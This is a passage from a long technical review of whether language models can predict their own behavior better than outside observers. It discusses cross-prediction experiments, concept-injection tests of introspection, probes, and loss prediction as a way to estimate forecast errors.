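| GPT-4 | 48.6% | 34.9% (GPT-4o) |

Llama beat GPT-4o by 17 points at predicting Llama's answers, although GPT-4o was the more capable model. GPT-4o also beat Llama at predicting GPT-4o's answers, so the result doesn't simply reflect one model's greater skill at this kind of question. GPT-3.5's advantage in predicting its own answers was only 0.8 points.

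More training data would narrow Llama's lead but probably not eliminate it. GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama rose from 30.8 percent with 1,000 training examples to 35.2 percent with 10,000, then stopped improving. With 30,000 examples it was 35.1 percent, compared with 31.8 percent in the main comparison, which would reduce Llama's lead to about 13 points. Asking the second model what "you" would do also seems to have had little effect on its accuracy. Changing "you" to "another model" raised GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting GPT-4 by less than a point, to 35.7 percent.

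Another result in the paper suggests that the second model was a weak outsider. Binder and colleagues compared every model's predictions with every model's behavior. After GPT-4o was trained to predict Llama, its predictions matched Llama's behavior 32 percent of the time and its own behavior 42 percent of the time. After Llama was trained to predict GPT-4o, its predictions matched GPT-4o's behavior 37 percent of the time and its own 45 percent of the time. All nine models trained to predict another model made predictions that matched their own behavior more often than their target's.

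Some models' behavior may be easier to predict than others', so these percentages are not perfectly comparable. Still, the second models seem to have learned how to answer this kind of question while basing their answers partly on what they themselves would do. That fits the idea that models predict their own behavior by simulating it. It also means that the second models learned less from the records than a good observer could have.

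The records showed the second model that the second character was "o", but not that the answer was "Togo". A stronger outsider could train on Llama's full answers until it imitated them well, then answer the new prompt as Llama would and read off the second character. This takes more computation than an immediate reply, so it would not count against introspection as Song and colleagues define it, but it would matter to a developer who wants to know whether asking Llama is worthwhile.

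Llama's lead of 13 to 17 points shows that its predictions contained information GPT-4o had not extracted from the records, but a better outsider might have extracted it.

### Predicting probabilities

Binder and colleagues also tested whether the models could predict how often they would give each answer. For each of 1,000 held-out prompts, they sampled 20 responses and 20 predictions at temperature 1. They grouped the answers by how often the model gave them, and measured the gap between this frequency and the average predicted probability in each group. The table shows the average gap in percentage points. Each model's rival is the other model, trained to predict it.

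| Property | GPT-4o predicts itself | Rival predicts GPT-4o | Llama predicts itself | Rival predicts Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First word | 6.2 | 22.7 | 3.1 | 24.0 |
| Second character | 12.5 | 20.9 | 8.7 | 21.3 |
| Fits an ethical description | 6.9 | 42.4 | 25.3 | 19.5 |
| Among certain options | 11.9 | 18.0 | 12.9 | 17.0 |

The models predicted themselves better in seven of the eight comparisons. This is surprising because they had trained only on their answers at temperature 0, which don't show how likely the alternatives were. Predictions of the second and third most common answers were even closer, with gaps of 3 to 5 points for the second character, although rarer answers also leave less room for large errors.

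Unlike calibration in Dawid's sense, this measure groups cases by what the model does rather than by what the forecaster predicts, so it penalizes a lack of knowledge. The outsider in the running example is perfectly calibrated in Dawid's sense, but predicts 0.7 when the true probability of compliance is 0.9, and 0.3 when it is 0.1. The average gap between the outsider's predictions and the true probabilities, over the three levels of probability, is 13 points.

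It can also miss errors. When the true probability is 0.5, the same outsider says 0.7 half the time and 0.3 the other half. Each forecast is off by 0.2, but the forecasts average 0.5, so the measured gap is zero. Computing each forecaster's Brier score before and after recalibration would avoid this problem.

### Changing the behavior afterwards

In another experiment, Binder and colleagues took a GPT-4o model that had learned to predict its own behavior and fine-tuned it on 1,000 ordinary answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with no hypothetical questions. On new prompts where the model's behavior had changed, its self-predictions matched its new behavior 35.4 percent of the time and its old behavior 21.7 percent of the time.

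For yes-or-no properties, every prediction must match either the old or the new behavior, so chance is 50 percent. GPT-4o's predictions matched its new behavior 76 percent of the time when it was asked whether its answer would fit an ethical description, and 66 percent of the time when it was asked whether its answer would be among certain options. GPT-4's results were similar, but Llama's were less consistent. On the question about options, Llama's predictions matched its old behavior 70 percent of the time.

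The experiment shows that GPT-4o wasn't just repeating memorized facts about itself, but it included no outside forecaster. An outsider who knew GPT-4o's old behavior and had seen the 1,000 new answers might also have predicted at least part of the change. Binder and colleagues call the result indirect evidence because the new examples probably don't fully determine the new behavior. They also found that fine-tuning on more of these answers made models lose the ability to predict their own behavior.

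### Longer answers

Self-prediction worked mainly for the beginning of an answer. The trained GPT-4o correctly predicted the first word of its answer 62 percent of the time, the second word 15 percent and the third word 9 percent. In earlier experiments, most models could not beat the baseline when asked to predict the name of the main character in a story they would write, the length of a response, or whether a film review would be positive. Binder and colleagues suggest that a model can't simulate that much text internally before it replies.

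They left these questions out of the main comparison because neither model could have shown an advantage on them. That is reasonable, but it means the average advantage applies only to properties that models had some success predicting about themselves. Fine-tuning also did not help GPT-4o predict whether a user's stated opinion would sway its answer, and it scored no better overall than a comparison model on a broad test of models' knowledge about themselves and their situation. The experiment therefore offers the least support for asking a model about its own behavior in long and complicated situations, where asking would save the most work.

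### Models without special training

Fine-tuning may create an ability that models don't normally have or use. Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Me, Myself, and π*, tested models without it. Their benchmark, Introspect-Bench, has 796 items in four tasks:

- predict a certain word of one's own answer;
- predict, without reasoning, what probabilities one would give to two options in an ethical dilemma after reasoning step by step;
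- identify which of several similar prompts led to one's own response;
- write clues to a secret word so that a fresh copy of the same model can guess it.

The paper reports that models predicted their own behavior better than other models predicted it (p = 0.021). The text defines the other models' score as the average over all of them, but a caption calls it the "average of the best-scoring models." Neither definition compares a model with the single best other model. If a model scores 55 at predicting its own behavior and three other models score 40, 50 and 60 at predicting it, the model beats their average of 50 even though one of them predicts it better.

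The paper's results table gives scores for ten models, along with a row called "self introspection" that it does not explain. If this row is the average for models predicting themselves, and the other rows show how well each model predicts the whole set, the advantage is small:

| Task | Models predicting themselves | Average of the ten models | Best of the ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word of an answer | 54.6% | 52.3% | 60.4% |
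| Conclusion after reasoning | 68.7% | 62.5% | 70.3% |
| Which prompt | 39.1% | 43.4% | 60.7% |
| Clues | 94.4% | 95.3% | 99.2% |
| All four | 64.2% | 63.4% | 66.9% |

On this reading, self-prediction is better than average on two tasks and worse than average on the other two. In each task, at least one model does better than self-prediction.

The rivals also had no records of the model they were predicting. The published prompts ask a model about its own output, such as a word "you will output". If the rivals received the same prompts, they were predicting their own answers, and any difference between models would look like privileged access. The choice of dilemmas would add to this effect. Naphade and colleagues kept only the 196 out of 750 on which three judge models strongly disagreed, and a rival that answers for itself is more likely to be wrong about another model's answers to these.

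They also found that GPT-5.2's predictions of its reasoned conclusions were closer to those conclusions than were the answers it gave when asked to decide immediately. They measured closeness with Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the extra logarithmic loss from using one set of probabilities in place of another, so it is a proper way to score the predictions. But this comparison had no outside forecaster either.

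The researchers found that another model, Qwen3-32B, spread its attention over more of the text when it predicted its conclusion than when it answered immediately. They conjecture that this leads to a broader analysis of the dilemma. If so, the model may have predicted its conclusion by analyzing the dilemma more carefully, which another model could also do.

In another experiment, Naphade and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to use arbitrary labels as the first or second word of its answers to 500 questions. The model then became better at predicting its first or second word, though it had never been trained to make such predictions. This shows that self-prediction can arise as a by-product of ordinary training, but not that the model has privileged access, because an outsider with the training data could have looked up the labels.

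### Predicting the effect of an edit

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, applied cross-prediction to the more practical question of whether a certain change to the prompt would have changed what the model did. They built an automated system, CHIVE, in which an AI investigator looks for unexpected behavior in responses to real users' prompts and edits the prompts to find the cause. For example, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a function in 26 of 30 responses. When the investigator renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error appeared in one of 30.

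Each experiment becomes a claim that an edit would substantially change how often a behavior occurs. The claim counts as true if the frequency moved by at least 50 percentage points and false if it moved by at most 15. A model sees the original conversation, including the response, and answers yes or no.

The researchers trained one copy each of Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on 23,944 claims about Qwen, and another copy of each on the same number of claims about Llama. They tested them on 1,497 new claims about Qwen and 1,392 about Llama. Neither model did better than the other on the claims about itself. All four trained models matched or came close to Claude Opus 4.8, a much more capable model that read the same conversations but had no training on the claims.

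A weak outsider is easier to beat, so it makes a positive result less convincing and a negative result more convincing. Here an outsider of about the same size was enough to match the model's self-predictions. Karvonen and colleagues used accuracy and AUROC, the probability that a forecaster ranks a randomly chosen true claim above a randomly chosen false one. AUROC is a suitable score because it depends only on the ranking, so a model doesn't lose points if its probabilities are all too high or too low.

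The experiment could still have missed a small advantage. In a comparison of a self-trained Qwen with Opus on the same claims, the 95 percent interval for the difference in AUROC extended about 0.02 on either side of the estimate. If the comparison between Qwen and Llama was similarly precise, it could not reliably detect an advantage smaller than about 0.02.

The choice of claims may also have removed cases where a model would have an advantage. Karvonen and colleagues excluded behavior that changed for no apparent reason, such as a character's name changing from "Sarah" to "Anna" after a slight rewording. They doubted that anyone could predict these changes from a describable property of the model. But a model that could simulate its own answer might not need such a description.

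With the excluded claims included, the self-trained Qwen did slightly better than Opus, by 0.015, mostly on the vaguer claims. Opus had no records of Qwen's behavior, so Qwen's training data could explain the difference. Using the same larger set to test the Llama that was trained on Qwen's claims would show whether it does.

### Other tests with small models

In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) reached a different conclusion on a narrower version of this task. They added hints such as "Hint: B" to questions and trained models to predict whether removing the hint would change the answer and, if so, what the new answer would be. According to Karvonen and colleagues, this study found privileged access in the same pair of models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B.

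Li and colleagues also trained models to describe which inputs activate particular internal features of Llama-3.1-8B. A judge model compared the descriptions with reference labels. Llama-3.1-8B scored 76 out of 100 on its own features, and Qwen3-8B scored 70 on the same features. The larger Llama-3.1-70B scored 64, but 74 when the researchers first trained a component to translate the smaller model's internal states into its own. Most of its disadvantage therefore came from difficulty interpreting the smaller model's internal states. Llama-3-8B, a close relative of the target, scored 77.

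Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, used reinforcement learning to reward models for good predictions. In one task, a model estimated the probability that an edit would change its answer. Its score was one minus the squared difference between the estimate and the observed frequency. This scoring rule is proper, like the Brier score. To compare models fairly, they subtracted from each model's score the score of a forecaster who always states the average frequency.

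Training improved the predictions, but models did not consistently predict their own answers better than other models did. Qwen could predict Llama's answers better than Llama could. Self-prediction did have an advantage in the comparison between Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS-20B. Zeng and colleagues conclude that success depends at least as much on general ability as on whether the model is predicting itself.

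### Why the results differ

The studies differ in what the models had to predict and in what the outsider had to work with.

| Study | What the models predict | What the outsider has | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binder and colleagues | A property of a short answer | The prompt and training on the target's properties | Accuracy and average gap in probability |
| Naphade and colleagues | Words, conclusions, prompts and clues | The same items, without training on the target | Depends on the task |
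| Karvonen and colleagues | Whether an edit changes a behavior | The target's full response and training on its claims | Accuracy and AUROC |

One likely reason the results differ is that they concern different kinds of behavior. A model's choice of the next animal in a sequence is largely arbitrary, so a reader has little evidence for predicting it, and a model that can start to compute its own answer has an obvious advantage. Claims about edits concern behavior with an identifiable cause, which a good reader can often find in the conversation.

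Response length also matters. To simulate the effect of an edit, a model would have to work out how a whole response would change, and how often, before answering yes or no. This is closer to predicting the main character of a story than to predicting the next animal, so the negative result for edits does not contradict the positive result for short answers.

Model size is another possible reason. The clearest advantages were in GPT-4o, GPT-4 and Llama 70B, while the tests on edits used much smaller models. But size cannot explain why the hint study found an advantage in the same two small models. Karvonen and colleagues are unsure why their result differs from that one. They suggest that such advantages may be fragile, or that models need more training when the behavior is more varied, because they must learn the target's general habits before they can benefit from privileged information.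 Researchers could test the second suggestion by increasing the training data and checking whether the model then predicts its own behavior better than the other model does.

None of these studies tested whether the self-forecast adds information to the outsider's forecast. This matters most for the negative results, because Qwen and Llama could be equally good at predicting Qwen while being right about different claims, like the two forecasters in the running example.

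Both models forecast the same 1,497 claims, so the data to check this already exist. A researcher could fit a combined forecast on some of the claims and test whether it beats Llama's forecast on the rest. Karvonen and colleagues ran a similar test with a tool that describes a model's internal states in words. Adding clues from these descriptions to the forecasts of a model that had read only the conversation raised AUROC by just 0.001.

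## What else could give a model an advantage in predicting itself?

After Llama 70B and GPT-4o had trained on the same records, Llama predicted its own answers better than GPT-4o predicted Llama's. But a model can have such an advantage without any special insight into itself. It may do better because no other model is as similar to it. It may also be using clues that anyone could read, or working out its answer early and then describing it. When researchers tamper with its internal states, it may only be reacting to something odd. Only some of these explanations are compatible with the claim that the model has privileged information.

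### Likeness between models

Two models trained on similar data often give similar answers. Each can then use its own answer to predict the other fairly well, and itself best. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (Song, Mahowald and Hu, 2025) tested whether models have any advantage in predicting themselves beyond this.

The researchers studied 21 open models from four families, with between 1.5 billion and 405 billion weights, and did not train any of them to predict itself. Each test item was a pair of nearly identical sentences, S₁ and S₂, only one of which was grammatical. The researchers first measured each model's preference directly, as log P(S₁) − log P(S₂), where P is the probability the model gives to a sentence. This difference describes the model's behavior, since a model generates text according to these probabilities. They then asked each model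 questions such as "Which sentence is a better English sentence?" and compared the probabilities it gave to the possible answers.

Next, they correlated each model's stated preferences with the direct preferences of every model, including its own. If a model has access to its own probabilities, its answers should follow those probabilities more closely than they follow a near twin's probabilities.

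On the 294 sentence pairs where the models differed enough to be informative, a model's answers correlated with its own probabilities no more strongly than with those of closely related models. The correlation was significantly lower only for unrelated models, by 0.03. The correlation between a model's answers and its own probabilities never exceeded 0.25. The more similar two models' probabilities were, the better one model's answers predicted the other's probabilities. After accounting for this similarity, the researchers found no extra advantage when a model's answers were used to predict its own probabilities.

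In a second experiment, models had to say which of two words better continues a text. The experiment used 1,000 items each from Wikipedia, recent news, grammatical nonsense and random strings of words. The last two kinds have no correct answer, so a model's answers could not match its preferences just by being correct. Again, models had no advantage in predicting themselves.

This is weaker evidence about self-forecasts than it may seem, because the questions were about English and did not require the models to predict their own behavior. Song and colleagues treat the questions as introspective because linguists use people's answers to them as evidence of unconscious knowledge of language. But a model with perfect access to its own probabilities could still ignore them and answer from what it has learned about grammar. The closest comparison was between models that differ only in the random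 numbers at the start of training, and it covered just one family, OLMo, in sizes of 7 and 13 billion weights.

Song and colleagues suggest that similarity between models might also explain the cross-prediction results, because Binder and colleagues did not control for it. Li and colleagues' study supports this, since Llama-3-8B described the internal features of a closely related model about as well as that model described its own.

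An advantage that comes from likeness can still involve privileged information. In the running example, the outsider sees only whether the user gives a professional reason (feature T), while the model's forecast also reflects its trained inclination to help with the subject (feature U). Suppose the outsider can also question a sibling model. The sibling had the same training from a different random start, and it has the same inclination as the model on 90 percent of subjects.

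| What the outsider can use | Brier score |
|---|---|
| T alone | 0.210 |
| T and the sibling's inclination | 0.184 |
| T and the model's own forecast | 0.170 |

The self-forecast adds 0.04 for an outsider without the sibling, but only 0.014 for one who has it, and it would add nothing for one who had a perfect twin. So U is privileged relative to outsiders who have only dissimilar models, but much less so relative to a developer who has trained several versions of the same model. So far, Llama's advantage has been shown only over GPT-4o, a dissimilar model, and no one has repeated the comparison with a sibling of Llama.

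### Clues that anyone can read

Some facts about a model leave traces in its text. Comsa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, discuss a model that wrote a short sentence about elephants and then used that sentence to judge whether its temperature was high or low. They count a correct answer as introspection under a deliberately light definition, which requires that a report accurately describe an internal state and that the state helped to cause the report.

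Temperature affects the sentence, but any reader can see the effect. In their paper on privileged self-access, Song, Lederman and colleagues repeated the test with two GPT and two Gemini models at 21 temperatures from 0 to 2. They asked for a factual sentence, a crazy sentence or just a sentence about elephants, unicorns or murlocs (creatures from a video game). Whatever the actual temperature, the models nearly always judged the temperature to be high after writing a crazy sentence and low after writing a factual one.

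The researchers then took the sentences written at temperatures of at most 0.5 or at least 1.5 and had all four models judge them, showing each model the request and the sentence. A model reflecting on a sentence it had just written was no more accurate than a different model reading that sentence, and neither did better than guessing. Both had the same text, and there was no sign that the self-reports drew on anything else.

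In principle, the model could have had an advantage. Temperature is applied only after the model has computed its probabilities, when a separate step chooses the token. Suppose that at temperature 1 a model gives one token a probability of 0.9 and another 0.1. The less likely token comes up about 1 percent of the time at temperature 0.5, 10 percent at temperature 1 and 25 percent at temperature 2. With a long enough text, the model could estimate its temperature by comparing the chosen tokens with the probabilities it had given them. Another model would have given different probabilities, so its estimate would be worse. The experiment therefore shows that these models did not use this information, but they may still have had it.

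Clues in the text can also explain a model's success on a test that seems to require access to its activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. Researchers sort sentences into two groups according to the model's activations, show the model some sentences labeled by group, and ask it to label new ones. Because the labels come from the model's activations, a high score seems to show that the model can access its internal states. Singh and colleagues found that simple classifiers could match the score using only the input words, in the form they have before the model's first layer of processing. When they used labels that no longer followed the meaning of the sentences, the model's accuracy fell almost to what it would get by always giving the more common label.

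They obtained a similar result for labels describing how strongly a model's own knowledge competes with a false statement in the prompt. Two models had predicted these labels with 42 to 54 percent accuracy. A classifier that saw only two names, such as "France" and "Rome", scored 50 to 57 percent. The comparison favored the classifier, which learned from 450 examples while the models had only 30 in their prompts. But an outsider can do at least as well as the models did without access to activations, so neither test is evidence of privileged information.

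### An outsider with the same budget

The temperature paper's definition of introspection excludes reports based on clues that anyone can read. It requires a process that is more reliable than any a third party could carry out with the same or less computation. Song and colleagues add that the third party must have no special knowledge of the situation, so the person who set the temperature does not qualify as one. Only the amount of computation counts, so it makes no difference if the third party has slower hardware. Song and colleagues also suggest that the definition could exclude very low-level states, such as the value of a single neuron.

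This amounts to choosing a class of outsiders by how much computation they use. If a model predicts its behavior in a one-word reply, the class contains every prediction method that takes no more computation than that reply. An outsider could train a small classifier or briefly consult another model of the same size, but could not run the original model a hundred times and count the results.

No experiment can try every such method, but a researcher can approximate doing so by making the outside forecast multicalibrated for a large class of test functions.

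The definition also compares reliability, but a less reliable forecaster can still add information. The model with a vague impression of U would not qualify as introspecting, because an outsider who only checks whether there is a professional reason predicts better with very little computation. Yet that model's forecast contains information the outsider lacks.

It is also unclear whether the budget includes training. This can decide whether a classifier belongs in the class, because a classifier may need thousands of records and a long period of training but then use far less computation than the model for each prediction.

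Copies are a harder problem, because a third party who asks a copy of the model the same question gets the same answer for the same amount of computation. No model can satisfy the definition unless it excludes copies. Geiping (2026), in *A Sense of Proprioception in Language Models*, notes that privileged access is harder to define precisely for digital systems because they can be replicated. He mentions the limit on computation, but also suggests limiting the outsider's information, for example by withholding the model's initial weights, its training data or the order of that data. The sibling models in the grammar study are outsiders of this kind, since they lack only the original model's random start.

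### Working out the answer early

If models predict themselves by self-simulation, as Binder and colleagues suggest, they have a real advantage. The list "Laos, Peru, Fiji" could continue equally well with "Togo", "Cuba" or "Chad", so a model's choice depends on details of its weights. The model uses those same weights when asked what it would choose. A second model has different weights and may choose a different country. Records of the first model's past answers show some of its habits, but not enough to predict many such choices.

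A model can have an advantage in predicting itself without representing anything about itself. Suppose a pocket calculator has a defect that makes it give 418 for 17 × 24 instead of 408, and someone adds a key that displays only the second digit of the result. The key displays 1, which correctly predicts the faulty calculator's own answer, whereas a working calculator with the same key would display 0. The faulty calculator predicts itself better than any working one does, although nothing in it represents the defect.

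Whether self-simulation counts as introspection depends on the definition. Binder and colleagues define introspection as access to facts about oneself that cannot be derived from one's training data alone, and self-simulation can provide such facts. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic considers this definition too weak because it would include what a model infers by reading its own output. Lindsey uses the word only for access to current internal states and calls self-prediction "self-modeling".

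Singh and colleagues require an introspective report to depend on privileged access and to come from a "second-order" computation, one that represents something about another internal state. They accept that self-simulation meets the first condition but argue that it fails the second. In their analogy, an ordinary computer program uses values in memory, while a "reflective" program can also obtain descriptions of those values and act on them. Nobody calls it introspection when a model judges whether a film review is positive, even though the model also gets that answer from its internal states.

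One reply draws on an account in the philosophy of mind, defended by Alex Byrne among others, that people find out what they believe by thinking about the world. If you ask someone whether they believe it will rain, they consider whether it will rain, without needing to inspect their own mind. If human self-knowledge works this way, it resembles self-simulation, and a second-order condition would exclude some of it too. Singh and colleagues acknowledge such accounts and direct their criticism at the stronger claim that language models have a dedicated ability to inspect their internal states.

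The dispute does not affect whether a self-forecast carries privileged information, because the forecast can improve the prediction of an outsider who cannot run the model whether or not the computation behind it was second-order. But the mechanism affects which behavior a model can predict, since self-simulation works only for what the model can compute before it replies.

Some self-knowledge is hard to explain by simulating a single answer. Singh and colleagues call an experiment by Plunkett and colleagues the most carefully controlled positive result in this field. Plunkett and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini to choose products such as apartments and refrigerators for 100 invented people. Each person's choices followed five randomly chosen weights, one for each attribute of the product. The models saw only examples of choices, but when asked in a separate conversation how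 much each attribute mattered, they gave answers that correlated at 0.54 and 0.50 with the weights behind their own choices. Without this training, the correlations were 0.10 and −0.01.

A model could not find an attribute's weight by simulating a single choice, because the weight is not a property of any one choice. The training may instead have given the models a stored description of their preferences. This information was privileged relative to the original models, which had seen none of the choices, but not relative to someone who could watch many choices and estimate the weights from them, as the researchers did.

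### Reacting to something odd

All the behavior discussed so far depends on the prompt, the weights and sometimes chance, so an outsider with enough computing power could work out its probabilities. Lindsey made this impossible by changing the model's activations directly. The experiments, called concept injection, work as follows:

1. Record the model's activations just before it replies to "Tell me about bread", and subtract the average activations for other words. What remains is a pattern associated with bread.
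2. Tell the model that a researcher may inject "thoughts" into it, and ask whether it detects one and what it is about.
3. In some trials, add the pattern to the model's activations at one layer. In the control trials, add nothing.
4. Count a success only if the model gives a coherent answer, reports an injected thought before mentioning the concept, and names the concept correctly.

Claude Opus 4.1, one of the two best models in the tests, succeeded in about 20 percent of trials at the best layer and strength. None of the standard Claude models gave a false alarm in 100 control trials. The injected patterns also did not make Opus 4.1 answer "yes" more often to unrelated questions whose correct answer was "no". But the question's wording strongly affected the results. When Lindsey asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, without explaining the experiment, just two of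 50 answers suggested awareness of the injected concept.

Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, repeated the experiment on the open model Gemma 3 27B with 500 concepts. They suspected that training models to refuse requests also teaches them to deny having thoughts, so they tested a second version of the model without the activation pattern that normally leads it to refuse.

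An outsider who sees only the prompt cannot distinguish injection trials from control trials. If the two are equally common, the outsider can only forecast 0.5, for a Brier score of 0.25. Knowing whether the model reported an injection lowers this score by

(d − f)² / (16s(1 − s)),

where d is the detection rate, f is the false alarm rate, and s is the average of the two.

| Model | Detection rate | False alarm rate | Improvement in Brier score |
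|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | about 20% | 0% | 0.028 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 10.8% | 0% | 0.014 |
| Gemma 3 27B without the refusal pattern | 63.8% | 7.3% | 0.087 |
| Gemma 3 27B before training as an assistant | about 40% | 42.3% | about 0 |

(For Claude, the detection rate counts only trials in which the model also named the concept.)

No outsider could get this information from the weights and the prompt, even with unlimited computing power, because neither shows whether a researcher has intervened. The reports are therefore privileged relative to anyone who sees only the text and does not know what the researcher did.

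In Lindsey's trials, "someone altered my activations" and "something is unusual" are either both true or both false, so a model could correctly answer "yes" by detecting anything unusual. To separate the two, Singh and colleagues added "gaslight" trials, in which they leave the activations alone but use a prompt to tell the model that it is obsessed with some concept X and must keep bringing it up. They used open models because nobody outside Anthropic can alter Claude's activations.

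When the only choices were "injected thought" and "no injection", Gemma 3 27B gave no false alarms on ordinary control trials and detected 10.9 percent of injections. But it also reported an injection in 48.5 percent of the gaslight trials. The researchers then added "manipulated prompt" as a third choice. With one wording of the question, Llama 3.1 70B answered as follows:

| What the researchers did | "Nothing" | "Injected thought" | "Manipulated prompt" |
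|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 66.1% | 11.7% | 22.3% |
| Injected a thought | 21.5% | 40.2% | 37.6% |
| Manipulated the prompt | 55.0% | 17.3% | 27.7% |

Its answers were close to chance with another wording. Singh and colleagues conclude that such reports may reflect a general sensitivity to irregularity and are not evidence that models monitor their own states.

The answers in the table are not pure guesses, since Llama said "injected thought" more than twice as often when the researchers had injected a concept as when they had manipulated the prompt. But it was right in only 40 percent of the injection trials, even at the layer and strength where it did best. That layer was near the start of the network, whereas Claude did best with injections about two thirds of the way through. Adding a concept so early may be much like changing the words of the prompt, which would make the two harder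 to tell apart.

This confusion matters less for the claim of privileged information than it seems. An outsider can identify the gaslight trials by reading the sentences about being obsessed with X in the prompt, but can't use the prompt to tell injection trials from control trials, because their prompts are identical. Llama reported one kind of tampering or the other in 78 percent of injection trials and 34 percent of control trials. Singh and colleagues agree that concept injection satisfies their first condition by design, but they object that it does not test the second.

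A report can carry information about a state without expressing knowledge of it, as slurred speech can reveal that someone is drunk whatever they say. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, found signs of this in two larger open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. At many layers, after a concept was injected, the models were as likely to say that another model had received an injected thought as to say that they had. In 29 percent of trials at one setting, Qwen claimed to feel as though it had hands. An outsider who knew how the model behaves could still use these false answers as evidence of an injection. But at some layers the models reported their own injections more often than they gave any of these false answers, so a general tendency to say "yes" explains only part of the result.

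The models were also much better at detecting an injection than at naming the concept. At the best layer for detection, Qwen reported 53.9 percent of injections, but it named the right concept in at most 13.9 percent of trials at any layer. Three quarters of its wrong guesses were "apple", whatever the researchers had injected. When Lederman and Mahowald stopped the injection before the model began its answer, detection hardly changed, but at later layers the model mentioned the right concept much less often. They conclude that the models detect that something is unusual but not what it is, which they still regard as a form of introspection.

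Macar and colleagues traced how Gemma detects injected concepts. Shortly after the injection layer, some internal features respond to disturbances in many different directions and suppress later features that would otherwise produce the answer "no". Gemma lacks this ability before it is trained as an assistant. In another model, OLMo, the ability first appeared when developers trained the model to prefer some answers over others. These findings are good evidence against the simplest explanation, that certain concepts just push the model toward "yes". But a mechanism that responds to many kinds of disturbance still detects anomalies, so the findings are compatible with Singh and colleagues' interpretation.

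### Outsiders who can see the activations

An outsider with access to the activations could detect an injection without the model's report by running the same prompt again without intervening and subtracting one set of activations from the other. At the layer of the injection, the difference would be the injected pattern. Flagging any activations that are unusually large overall might even be enough. Singh and colleagues mention a rule like this to show that a system can report interventions accurately without monitoring itself.

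If such a rule works, it takes less computation and is more reliable than asking Claude, so Claude's reports would not count as introspection under the compute-based definition. But Lindsey considers that definition compelling and in line with the experiment's criteria. The conclusion about Claude's reports is compatible with Lindsey's view only if the third party sees the text and not the activations.

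With access to the activations, researchers can also test whether an accurate report depends on the state it describes. In *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection*, Tang, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained small models to report things like the activation of a single neuron. After ordinary training, the reports correlated strongly with the neuron's natural values. The researchers then replaced the value with a random one while the model was running. For neurons in late layers, the reports usually did not change to match. The models had learned to estimate the value from other signals that normally accompany it, which the researchers call "causal bypass". An outsider who saw only the text might be able to learn some of the same estimates.

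When Tang and colleagues included replaced values in the training, the reports followed those values much better and also became more accurate for natural values in unfamiliar kinds of text. The researchers argue that a model should succeed with both natural and altered values, because it may be using a bypass if it succeeds only with natural ones, or detecting anomalies if it succeeds only with altered ones. Concept injection tests only altered states, but a self-forecast normally depends on natural ones. Claude's success with injected thoughts is therefore little evidence that it can forecast its ordinary behavior.

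Geiping trained models to report naturally occurring internal states that readers of the text cannot easily guess. For example, some models send each token through a few of many parallel components, called experts, and Geiping asked which expert a certain layer had ranked highest for a given word. One model had 256 to choose from. Geiping reports that models can learn to answer such questions without losing other abilities. An outsider with the weights and the text could calculate the answer exactly, so this information is privileged only relative to outsiders who lack the weights or the computing power.

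Researchers may even be able to recognize accurate self-reports without reading them. In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) repeated the experiment with invented people's preferences using the open model Qwen3-32B. Early in training, the model already chose well, but its reports correlated at only 0.25 with the weights behind its choices. The correlation later rose to 0.83, even though the model had no practice at reporting.

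The researchers then trained 32 pairs of models to make choices for new people, starting one model in each pair from the early version and the other from the late version. Both models in each pair chose well, but only the one based on the late version reported its preferences accurately. For each model, they measured which of the newly trained weights mattered for choosing and which mattered for reporting. The average similarity between the two was 0.34 for the models that reported accurately and 0.08 for the others, where 1 means that both tasks used these weights in the same way.

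This suggests that the accurate reports drew on some of the same internal information as the choices. But every accurate model came from the late version and every inaccurate one from the early version, so the measure may partly reflect how long the original model had trained. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to compare accurate and inaccurate models that started from the same version.

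## Can a model know more about its errors than its stated confidence shows?

A model's internal states can contain information that its stated forecast leaves out. Researchers look for this information with a probe, a small classifier trained on the model's activations, which often predicts the model's mistakes better than the model's own confidence does. The theory of loss prediction helps explain what such a result means by treating a forecast's error as something a second forecaster can try to predict.

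### The error a forecast implies

A calibrated forecast of p has an expected squared error of p(1 − p), so every probability implies an estimate of its own error. For a forecast of 0.7, that estimate is 0.21. In *When does a predictor know its own loss?*, Gollakota, Gopalan and colleagues (2025) ask when a second forecaster, which they call a loss predictor, can estimate the error more accurately than the forecast itself implies.

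In the earlier example, every prompt receives a forecast of 0.7, but the model complies with half of the prompts at a rate of 0.9 and with the other half at a rate of 0.5. The squared error is 0.09 when the model complies and 0.49 when it refuses.

| Prompts | Compliance rate | Error implied by the forecast | True expected error |
|---|---|---|---|
| First half | 0.9 | 0.21 | 0.9 × 0.09 + 0.1 × 0.49 = 0.13 |
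| Second half | 0.5 | 0.21 | 0.5 × 0.09 + 0.5 × 0.49 = 0.29 |
| All | 0.7 | 0.21 | 0.21 |

The forecast is calibrated, and the average error it implies is correct. But a loss predictor that can distinguish the two halves will estimate a loss of 0.13 for one and 0.29 for the other, so its estimates contain information that the forecast does not.

In *Beyond calibration*, Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux (2022) study grouping loss, the added error from giving the same forecast to cases with different true probabilities. Here it is 0.04, because forecasting the halves separately would lower the Brier score by that much. They found grouping loss in modern image and text networks, especially on data unlike the training data. *Reconfidencing LLMs from the Grouping Loss Perspective* (2024) applies the idea to language models by comparing error rates between subgroups of answers with the same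 stated confidence. This gives only a lower bound on the grouping loss, since answers within a subgroup may still have different chances of being right.

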